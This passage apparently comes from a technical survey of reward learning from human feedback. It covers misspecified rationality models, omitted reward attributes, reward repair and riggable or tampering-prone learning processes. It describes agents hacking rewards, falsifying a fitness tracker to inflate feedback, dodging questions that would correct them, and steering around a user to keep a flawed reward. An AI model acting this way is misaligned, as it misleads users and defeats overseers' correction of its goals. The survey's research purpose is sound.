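The Boltzmann model is much more robust. The learner will still find the best policies if the teammate's most common action is always the best one, even if the teammate makes far more mistakes with cups than with plates. The teammate who wrongly thinks the floor is wet doesn't meet this condition, because they usually choose the long route when the short one is best.

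Suppose instead that the teammate knows the floor is dry and doesn't mind the edge, so w = 0, but chooses much less reliably than the robot assumes, with β = 0.1 instead of 1. They push the robot to the long route by mistake on 40% of trips. A robot that considers every possible w infers that w = 3.6, because a reliable teammate with that w would lose only 0.4 by choosing the long route and would push the robot to it equally often. Despite the wrong estimate, the robot still prefers the short route, which it values at −7.6, compared with −8 for the long route. This is consistent with the theorem.

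This protection holds only in the environment where the robot learned. If someone opens a detour of 7 steps, the robot takes it to avoid the edge and wastes 3 steps on every trip. The protection also requires a reward that can offset the error in β, which a robot that considers only w = 0 and w = 6 doesn't have. A push rate of 40% fits w = 6 better than w = 0, so the odds of w = 6 typically grow by about 35% with each trip that the robot starts along the edge, until it is almost certain that w = 6, which is wrong.

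Errors in the discount or the dynamics are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that any error in either can give the learner a reward with the wrong best policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that the effect can be large however small the error, though they had presumed in 2022 that a small error would have only a small effect.

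The difference between two rewards can be measured by removing the parts of each that come from potential shaping or from redistribution over next states, rescaling what remains to length 1, and halving the distance between the results. This measure is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.71 if they are completely unrelated. With any error in the assumed discount or dynamics, however small, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

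Potential shaping shows how this happens. Suppose the robot assumes a discount of 0.90, but the teammate's is 0.91. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ at a doorway, using the robot's discount, adds 0.90 × Φ when an agent enters and subtracts Φ when it leaves one step later. This doesn't affect the robot's predictions, so the learned reward may contain any amount of it. But an agent that later plans with the correct discount values the subtraction at 0.91 × Φ at the time of entry, so it loses 0.01 × Φ each time it passes through. The loss is only 0.1 if Φ is 10, but it is 100 if Φ is 10,000, which can make the agent avoid the doorway even when something valuable lies behind it.

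The result therefore depends on allowing rewards with huge potentials. A learner that strongly prefers small rewards would probably avoid the extreme cases. Skalse and Abate say restricting the candidate rewards may remove some of their negative results, but the designer then has to make sure the true reward is still among the candidates.

They also prove that, for the Boltzmann model and every other model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce almost the largest possible error in the inferred reward. For example, with β = 1, a teammate who values shelf arrangement A at 0.02 more than B chooses A 50.5% of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.5%, the robot infers the opposite preference, and the distance between the two rewards is 1, although choosing B loses only 0.02. The distance doesn't reflect how much is at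 stake, but a learner that doesn't know β can't determine the stakes either.

### A more hopeful analysis

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also proves a worst-case result. When actions can vary continuously, like the force of a push, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose data lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. This person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which they would be vastly more likely to choose under one particular reward than the model predicts. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan think this is unlikely in practice, because real biases rarely coincide so precisely with the data.

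The paper then excludes such people by assumption. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for the real person and for the model. Roughly, if a higher w makes the teammate less willing to use the edge, a still higher w must not make them more willing again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

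Here c measures how strong the concavity is, and the divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices in the situations they meet. As the human model improves, the divergence falls, and the limit on the reward error falls in proportion. The assumption is plausible for many biases, but it fails in a simple navigation task in the paper.

For two biases, the paper also gives an upper limit on the divergence itself, proportional to the person's error about the dynamics or the discount. These limits can be too loose to help. In a task with five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount of 0.9, the divergence can't exceed about 22. But if the person misjudges the chance of slipping by 5 percentage points, the formula gives a limit of 100.

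The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and a learner inferred the pad's position from their play. The players handled gravity badly and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and gave the learner models of the players that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The more closely the model matched the players, the more accurate the inferred position became, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward. However, the models improved by moving directly towards the imitated behaviour, so a designer who corrects one bias but overlooks another may not see the same steady progress.

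The two analyses seem to contradict each other about the discount, since Hong and colleagues give a limit proportional to the error and Skalse and Abate say that no useful limit exists. They differ in which rewards they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward, and in their experiments only one number was unknown, such as the position of the pad, so large potentials could not enter the learned reward. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, and they object that most real problems don't have a unique answer. Hong and colleagues' result is the better guide for a robot that learns one weight, but a neural network that can represent almost any reward is closer to the case Skalse and Abate describe.

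### Trusting the teammate too much or too little

A real robot has limited feedback, so a wrong β can harm it even if it considers many rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using simulated people to help a robot learn what the coloured cells of a grid were worth. The robot received only five demonstrations, comparisons or stops. When it assumed β = 1 but the person was much noisier, its regret was much higher than if it had known the true β. It lost little when the person was more reliable than it assumed.

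The kitchen example has the same asymmetry. A teammate with w = 0 pushes the robot to the long route by mistake with probability 0.40 if β = 0.1, 0.018 if β = 1, and 0.0003 if β = 2. The higher the β the robot assumes, the more strongly a single slip counts against the true reward. If the teammate is reliable but the robot assumes β = 0.1, each trip that the teammate lets pass lowers the odds of w = 6 by 25%, compared with 88% if the robot assumes β = 1. The robot then needs seven or eight such trips to learn what it could have learned from one, but its belief moves in the right direction. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to choose a value that is too low.

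A robot can also estimate β. Ghosal and colleagues had each simulated person give feedback on four rewards that the robot already knew, then chose the β that best explained that feedback. The robot then did almost as well as with the true β. Fitting β also helped with people who undervalued the future or attended mainly to the most intense moments, although neither bias follows the Boltzmann formula. It didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and a robot that knew the actual bias often did much better than one that only fitted β.

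The researchers repeated the test with seven people, who gave demonstrations through slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference to learning from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose what feedback to ask for, because a robot that overestimates people's skill with the controls requests too many demonstrations. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

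An accurate β also can't correct a wrong idea of why people make mistakes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond those steps. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In the paper's tests, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself did when the learner knew about it.

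More recent work combines several kinds of feedback, so that one kind can compensate for errors in the human model used for another. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, trained a learner on simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, with a separate human model for each. They then made one model wrong at a time. The learner assumed that people were more reliable than they were when giving comparisons or demonstrations. The researchers added noise to the ratings, and for stops they made the learner misjudge how readily people intervene. The table gives the share of its normal performance that the learner kept in two grid tasks.

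| Feedback with the wrong model | Learner with only this feedback | Learner with all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% and 25% | 90% and 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% and 10% | 38% and 50% |
| Ratings | 72% and 51% | 100% and 100% |
| Stops | 35% and 22% | 100% and 90% |

Other feedback largely made up for errors about comparisons, ratings and stops, but not for errors about demonstrations. The learner with all four kinds of feedback may have done better partly because it had more feedback in total. When the researchers kept the total fixed in these grid tasks, one informative kind of feedback often beat a mixture. The results are also averages of only ten runs, which varied widely.

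### A small average error and a large loss

A developer can check a learned reward by comparing its predictions with feedback not used in training. Accurate predictions there don't limit the regret, because the agent will look for the options with the highest learned reward, and these may be rare in the data.

Suppose the kitchen teammate has w = 6, so the long route is best, with a return of −8. A developer tests the learned reward on 1,000 recorded trips. It gives the correct return for 999 of them, all along the usual routes. The remaining trip took a 3-step shortcut through a corner where a toddler plays, and the teammate assigns a penalty of 55 to that shortcut in addition to the 3 steps. Its true return is −58, but its learned return is −3. The average error is 55/1,000 = 0.055, and the learned reward correctly predicts at least 99.8% of comparisons between random pairs of trips. But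 the robot chooses the shortcut every time because it has the highest learned return, so the robot's regret is 50 per trip relative to the long route.

A short calculation shows what a test of this kind can guarantee. Let r be the true return and r̂ the learned return, b the best route and c the route the robot chooses. The robot chose c because r̂(c) is at least r̂(b), so

regret = r(b) − r(c) ≤ |r(b) − r̂(b)| + |r̂(c) − r(c)|.

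Only the errors on two routes matter. If every route makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, these two errors add up to at most ε/p. In the kitchen, this bound is 0.055/0.001 = 55, close to the actual regret of 50. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, but keeping regret below 1 would require an average error below 0.001. The guarantee is useless for longer tasks. An agent that makes 20 moves with four choices each has about a trillion possible routes, and almost none of them appear in the data.

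Even a very accurate reward may not be enough if the robot will work in a new environment, because some environments amplify the effect of small errors in the reward. For this reason, Hong and colleagues measured those errors instead of lost performance. They could not derive any limit on the loss without knowing the new environment.

The distance between a learned reward and the true one can also be a poor guide to performance when the environment stays the same. Baur and colleagues measured this distance in a way that ignores potential shaping and scale. In one grid task, the reward closest to the truth, at a distance of 0.380, produced a policy that scored 82 on a scale where training on the true reward scores 100. Another combination of feedback gave a reward farther from the truth, at 0.520, but its policy scored 94. In most of their tests, though, the learner with all four kinds of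 feedback did well on both distance and policy score.

### When the reward leaves something out

Sometimes the teammate's feedback covers only part of what they care about. Suppose a robot has 100 minutes a day for two chores and spends x minutes on the dishes and y on the floor. The teammate values the result at √x + √y, so each extra minute on a chore is worth less than the one before. All their feedback has been about the dishes, and the learned reward depends only on x.

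| Minutes on dishes | Minutes on floor | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

If the robot starts with 10 minutes of dishes, optimising the learned reward helps at first. Up to an even split, the learned reward ranks every pair of days correctly, so data from such days would not reveal a problem. Beyond that, every minute on the dishes does harm. At 90 minutes, the teammate is only as well off as at the start, and full optimisation leaves them with 10.0 instead of 14.1. The last minute alone accounts for almost 1 of that loss.

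In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this problem in general. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's reward covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward ends at its minimum, as happens to the floor.

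Their main theorem concerns losses without limit. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition, since each further improvement in an attribute then adds less value relative to the resources it takes. If the condition holds and an attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough, optimisation will eventually push the person's utility down to any given level, however low, whatever algorithm the robot uses. They also prove the converse, that such losses are guaranteed only if the condition holds.

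This theorem doesn't apply to the chores example because the floor can't get less than 0 minutes, and the true value never falls below 10. Suppose instead that x and y are levels of quality that can become negative, with x + y = 4 and a true value of −exp(−x) − exp(−y). Moving from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the value from −1.02 to −0.27. The value then falls back to −1.02 at x = 4, to −54.6 at x = 8, and to about −2,981 at x = 12.

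The theorem assumes that the robot can keep optimising and that the missing attribute competes with the others for the same resources. These assumptions don't fit every task. If cleaning the dishes also made the floor cleaner, leaving the floor out of the reward might do no harm. The theorem also describes only what happens in the limit, so it doesn't show when the damage begins. In an example from the paper, a website's ranking system optimises advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but ignores diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

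### When a rough reward is good enough

A learned reward usually gives a feature the wrong weight instead of ignoring it, and a moderate error in the weight may do little harm. If the robot in the chores example maximises √x + a × √y, it spends 100 × a²/(1 + a²) minutes on the floor. With a = 0.8 it loses 0.6% of the best possible value for the teammate, with a = 0.5 it loses 5%, and with a = 0.1 it loses 23%. Moderate errors lose little because small shifts in time near the best split barely change the value.

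In other tasks, an error in the weight makes no difference unless it puts the estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. In the kitchen with the usual two routes, any estimate of w above 4 leads to the long route, so a robot that estimates w = 100 still chooses the right route for a teammate with w = 6. The error would matter if, for example, building work lengthened the long route to 11 steps. The robot would then keep taking the long route when the short one was better, and would lose 1 per trip.

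If the learned return of every available option is within ε of its true return, the robot's regret is at most 2ε. If the best option's true return also exceeds every other option's by more than 2ε, the robot is certain to choose it. An approximate reward can therefore work well in a small, familiar environment but fail when the robot gets new options, for which the error may be larger than ε.

A designer can try to keep the robot within the range where its reward is reliable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every attribute missing from its reward constant, any increase in that reward also benefits the person. Suppose the robot spends 10 minutes on dishes and 50 on the floor and is idle for 40. If it must not reduce the time for the floor, any extra time for dishes has to come from its idle time, and using that time raises the true value from 10.2 to 14.1. But the designer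 has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse the case where a person updates the robot's reward at regular intervals. The teammate could, for example, add the floor to the reward once it began to look dirty.

Developers of chat assistants often use a looser restriction, a penalty for behaving too differently from an earlier *reference policy*. This can work well if the reference policy is already good, but it also limits how much the agent can improve. A robot that stays close to a poor reference policy avoids the worst ways of exploiting its reward but doesn't become much more useful.

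### Repairing a reward with a few comparisons

A developer can also correct the reward after seeing what the agent does with it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated this with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. Reward hacking means scoring well on the specified reward by doing something its designer didn't want. The method starts from a reward that a person wrote by hand and learns a correction to add to it:

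repaired reward = original reward + correction.

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method updates the correction. The agent's behaviour is a good place to look for errors because the agent learns to do whatever the reward overrates. In the kitchen, the robot would take the shortcut past the toddler, and the first comparison with the long route would reveal the error that had not shown up in 999 ordinary trips.

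If a person prefers the long route to the shortcut, the method could fit that comparison by either lowering the value of the shortcut or raising that of the long route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that hand-written rewards usually err by being too generous. Where the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, their method therefore penalises changes to the value of the option the person preferred, so it mostly lowers the value of the other one. Where the original reward ranks a pair correctly, the method penalises changes to both values. These penalties fade over time, so the method can also correct other kinds of error.

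They tested the method on four simulated tasks from a 2022 benchmark for reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | Behaviour it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | It left out the political cost of lockdowns | The agent kept strict rules even when few people were infected |
| Dosing insulin | It put the cost of treatment first | The agent sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
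| Controlling automated cars | It measured average speed | The cars blocked a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway |
| Watering tomatoes | It counted tomatoes that only looked watered | The agent never watered all of them |

After two rounds of repair, the method did better than every alternative in three of the tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and staying close to the reference policy. By the end, the method matched or beat all of them in every task and did better than the reference policy. Even a random reference policy was good enough for the comparisons. Each result is an average of only three runs.

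Several of the other methods sometimes got worse as they received more comparisons. The researchers attribute this to small changes in the reward causing large changes in the agent's performance. Their own method was more stable, but the repaired rewards were not always safe to optimise further. When they trained agents on these rewards for longer, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

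The method also has theoretical guarantees. A version with extra exploration has a total regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This result assumes that the return is a weighted sum of known features and that people compare options by the Boltzmann formula. For the version in the experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove only that, given unlimited error-free comparisons, the final policy will be at least as good as the reference policy, which is a very weak guarantee when the reference policy is random.

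In these tests, a simulated evaluator made all the comparisons, judging complete courses of action by the true reward with Boltzmann noise. The experiments therefore show how to correct a wrong reward when the model of the human is right. If a teammate wrongly thought the floor was wet, they would usually rank the short route below the long one, and the same method could then turn a correct reward into a wrong one.

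## What goes wrong when an agent can influence the feedback that sets its reward?

An agent that can influence the feedback that sets its reward can score well either by doing what is currently rewarded or by steering the feedback towards a reward that is easier to satisfy. Steering can earn a higher score even when it is the worse choice under every reward the agent is considering. A fixed wrong reward can already do the teammate a lot of harm, but an agent that can influence the feedback also has a reason to interfere with the correction of its reward.

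In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose relying on such correction. They argue that when people judge an agent's actions before seeing the consequences, the agent never discovers strategies that those people fail to appreciate, which limits what it can achieve. They would instead use *grounded rewards*, which measure what happens after the agent acts. Examples are a resting heart rate, an exam result, or a user's report of how tired they felt after exercise.

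No single measurement expresses what a user wants, so the reward has to combine several and adapt. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. In the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of measurements with weights w, the levels are:

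- lower level: the agent looks for the policy π_w with the highest expected return under the weights w;
- upper level: the system changes w to make the user as satisfied as possible with π_w.

Suppose a fitness assistant can prompt its user to walk either only during the day or at night as well. Its reward is the number of steps recorded per day, in thousands, plus v times the hours of sleep.

| What the assistant does | Recorded steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Satisfaction out of 10 |
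|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts day and night | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Prompts by day only | 10 | 8 | 7 |

If v starts at 0, the assistant prompts day and night, because that totals 14 and letting the user sleep totals only 10. The user complains, and the system raises v. At v = 2 the totals are 24 and 26, so the assistant lets the user sleep. A little feedback has corrected the reward, and the assistant can go on learning from its measurements without further help.

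Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in letting people's feedback change an agent's goal. An agent told to make paperclips could change its goal when people showed concern, before it consumed the Earth's resources. People similarly correct the goals they set for each other when they notice somebody gaming the system. Silver and Sutton also expect real-world trials to slow any self-improvement, because the trials take time. They concede that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, that such agents may be harder to interpret, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

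Silver and Sutton have since founded companies to build agents that learn from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026) reports that the company is valued at $5 billion in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

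### When satisfaction becomes the target

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would fail. If human feedback helps set the reward, the agent can score better by forcing or manipulating people into giving good feedback, or by falsifying the measurements. In one of his examples, the agent attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker.

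The fitness assistant could do something less dramatic, such as recalibrating the tracker to count arm movements as steps. The record would then show 16,000 steps a day, although the user walks only 4,000. The user sleeps 8 hours and, pleased with the figures, reports a satisfaction of 9. The reward is now 16 + 8v, compared with 10 + 8v for honest daytime prompts and 14 + 5v for prompts day and night. Recalibration therefore gives the highest reward for every v ≥ 0. The user's reported satisfaction is also higher than ever, so there is no reason to change anything at the upper level.

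Byrnes also argues that adjusting the reward can't help if every reward the system can choose leads to bad behaviour. He imagines a system whose reward is a weighted sum of a hundred measurements, with adjustable weights, and calls the range of possible rewards a "snake pit". He gives examples but no proof, and the neural network that Silver and Sutton have in mind could represent many more rewards than a weighted sum. One of them might compare the tracker's step count with the location of the user's phone. But the system would find that reward only if the user were dissatisfied with the false step count, and the user doesn't know that it is false.

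Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that user feedback can also be the agent's single overall reward, with the measurements used only to obtain it. Byrnes replies that this makes the feedback itself the agent's target.

An agent needs little capability to distort feedback. It can find by trial and error that a generous step count or a flattering message raises satisfaction, and assistants trained on user feedback have already learned to manipulate some users. But an agent must be able to make long plans in the real world to coerce the user, hide its intentions or resist changes to its reward. Developers usually train an agent, look at what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works for now, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the intervention and plan around it. He exempts the language models of 2025 from this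 prediction because he thinks they got most of their behaviour from imitating human text.

The claim that every reward in the family is bad depends more heavily on what the agent can do. The reward v = 2 is good as long as the fitness assistant can only send prompts, but becomes bad when the assistant gains control of the tracker. Trial-and-error correction is therefore reasonable for an agent with few options, provided that the user notices problems in time, reports them honestly and can still change the reward, but each new option puts one of these conditions at risk.

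Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would weaken the agent's reasons to gain power over the user, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out mathematically what goes wrong when an agent learns its reward and pursues it at the same time. In their model, a history h is everything the agent has done and observed by the end of its task. A learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value

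V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h),

where the first sum is over histories and the second over reward functions. Choosing π changes which histories are likely. Each history affects the value twice, through the score R(h) and through the probabilities of the reward functions that do the scoring. An agent can therefore gain by changing what happens or by changing the scorer.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is easier, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor one gives 1. The child always learns in the same way, but the properties of this learning process depend on what the child believes about the parents.

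| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

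A reward-learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probability that the agent ends up with each. It is *unriggable* if that average is the same whatever the agent does. For example, if a child asking a parent which career to pursue already knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child picks the career by picking which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

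A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward function, and the agent only learns about those facts. If the parents agree, there is a right answer before the child asks, and either parent will reveal it. If two independent coin tosses decide what the parents say, there may be no such answer. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child becomes certain of one or the other depending on which parent it asks, and no fact about the parents can make both conclusions right. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the agent can't change the facts.

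The kitchen robot that uses Bayes' rule has an uninfluenceable process. If it sets off along the edge, it expects a 45% chance of a push, which would raise its belief in w = 6 to 98%, and a 55% chance of no push, which would lower it to 11%. The average is still 50%, apart from rounding, so the robot can't expect to move its belief in either direction. A cruder robot might set w to 6 after a push and to 0 otherwise. It could make its first trip while the teammate was out of the room, conclude that w = 0, and value the short route at −4 from then on. The Bayesian robot wouldn't change its belief after that trip, as long as it knew the teammate wasn't there to push.

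### Pointless questions and questions nobody asks

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example in a small grid. The agent starts one square from the father and two squares from the mother, in opposite directions. Money is one step north and a stethoscope is one step south. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and every step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines which reward function it gets. If it visits neither, its reward is an equal mixture of the two.

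The researchers compared this standard agent with one whose reward is whatever the mother would say if asked, and they treated her answer as correct. In the table, the nominal score is what the standard agent expects under its own learning process, and the true score is based on the mother's answer.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Nominal score | True score | Comparison agent's score |
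|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent already knows her answer, but its reward function changes only if it hears her say it. So the agent walks to the mother and back before taking the money, and needs five steps instead of one.

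Not asking does more harm when both parents would say doctor. If the agent asks, it is left with the doctor reward, which is worth at most 1. If it doesn't ask, half of its reward still comes from banking, so the money gives it 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor reward, which is the correct one here, it has achieved nothing and lost 0.1 for the step. A fitness assistant could avoid a question for the same reason. If it expects its user to object to night-time prompts, and only an objection would change its reward, it scores better by never raising the subject.

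When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects a reward of 9.7 if he says banker and 0.7 if he says doctor, for an average of 5.2. But in half of the cases the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then gets only the −0.3 for its three steps, so its true average is 2.45. The comparison agent walks further but gets twice the average reward.

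The size of the last loss depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as right. If they hadn't specified which parent was right, asking the nearer one wouldn't be a mistake. The pointless question and the refusal to ask don't depend on that decision, because in both cases the agent already knows everything the parents could tell it. The scores follow almost directly from the set-up, so the experiment illustrates the logic but doesn't show how often real systems would behave this way.

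### Certain losses and reversed goals

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower than an alternative under every candidate reward function. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
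| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right. But a child who asks the mother ends up with the banker reward and scores 9, while one who asks the father ends up with the doctor reward and scores 1, so an agent that maximises V asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. One policy does so relative to another if all its possible outcomes are worse than all of the other's, under every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this when it acts optimally. If the process is riggable, the candidate reward functions can always be replaced with others that make the optimal agent do it, even if the agent's beliefs respond to events exactly as before. Whether a riggable process causes a certain loss therefore depends on the candidate reward functions.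 Without the penalty, for example, the child just picks the easier career. The designer of a riggable process thus can't rely on the process itself to prevent such losses.

An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to reverse its goal. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. The chance of each reward function is 50% whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable, but the swap reverses the agent's goal in every game. The agent chooses to swap because it will then be rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

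The gap between unriggable and uninfluenceable is partly a matter of which environments and rewards one allows. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every history and so the same optimal behaviour. For the parents who toss coins, they construct one with these rewards:

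- 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor if both would say banker;
- 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker if both would say doctor;
- an equal mixture if they would disagree.

A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know what the father would say. Averaging the reward over his two possible answers gives exactly the banker reward, as before. The learning process now only uncovers facts, but the resulting reward counts success as a doctor against the child, which neither parent intended. An uninfluenceable learning process guarantees that the agent can't change the facts that fix its reward, but somebody still has to choose the right facts.

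A fixed reward is a simpler example of the same limit. If an agent always gets one point for each report of satisfaction, it has nothing to learn about its reward, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. But the agent still has an incentive to produce those reports by any means that work. Treating user feedback as the single overall reward, as in Silver and Sutton's footnote, therefore avoids rigging in this formal sense but does not answer Byrnes's objection.

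### The reward that would have been learned

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general remedy, which is to base the reward on what would have happened if nobody had switched the agent on. In their example, an agent is told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If the reward is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence it. The agent can still write a message, but it can't learn from that message what would otherwise have been there.

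To apply this to any learning process, a designer chooses a default policy π₀ and defines the reward by

P(R | environment) = Σ P(h | π₀, environment) × P(R | h),

with the sum over histories. The agent predicts what it would have learned by following π₀, then pursues that reward by any policy it likes. The comparison agent in the grid works this way. Its default policy is to walk straight to the mother, which is why its reward is her answer whether it visits her or not.

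The remedy has a drawback when feedback is meant to correct what the agent does. Suppose the fitness assistant's default policy is to record steps and sleep without sending prompts. Under that policy the user sleeps well and never complains, so v would have stayed at 0. If the assistant instead prompts day and night and the user complains, v still doesn't change, because the user would not have complained under the default policy. The remedy removes the assistant's reason to manipulate the user's satisfaction, but it also prevents the user from correcting the assistant.

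A better default policy could recover some of this. The assistant might begin by describing possible plans and asking whether prompts at night would be acceptable. The answer would then count, and the assistant's later conduct couldn't affect it. But the designer has to make sure the questions cover whatever will matter, and nobody would think to ask about a plan like the recalibrated tracker.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to change. Silver and Sutton's proposal relies for safety on changes made while the agent runs, so making the process fully uninfluenceable would remove the intended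 safeguard.

### Which designs give a reason to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) looks for agent designs that accept changes to their reward without trying to cause or prevent them. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect the agent's decisions, the state of the world, the reward function in use and the rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. If every chain from that thing to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the only reason it could have to influence the thing is to make it more informative. A diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

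An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will actually receive. If its reward function can change, a chain runs from its present action through the future reward function to future rewards, so it may have a reason to tamper. Schmidhuber proposed an early solution, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward optimisation. At time k the agent plans with the reward function it has now:

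- ordinary agent: maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_t);
- current-reward agent: maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

Here S_t is the state at a later time t, and Θ_t is the reward function in use at that time. The current-reward agent gains nothing from a future reward function that gives higher rewards, because it evaluates future states with its current reward function.

If an agent that can influence its feedback foresees that a new reward function would make it work towards something else later, it tries to keep the old one. If it instead plans as though it will always pursue its current reward, it has no reason to cause or resist a change.

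Everitt and colleagues illustrate the designs with an agent that should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. Its reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Design | Possible reason to influence its reward function or the feedback | What it does |
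|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | To receive more reward | Sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward, allowing for later changes | To keep its present reward function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | None | Passes the user and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | To make feedback more informative about the true reward | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |
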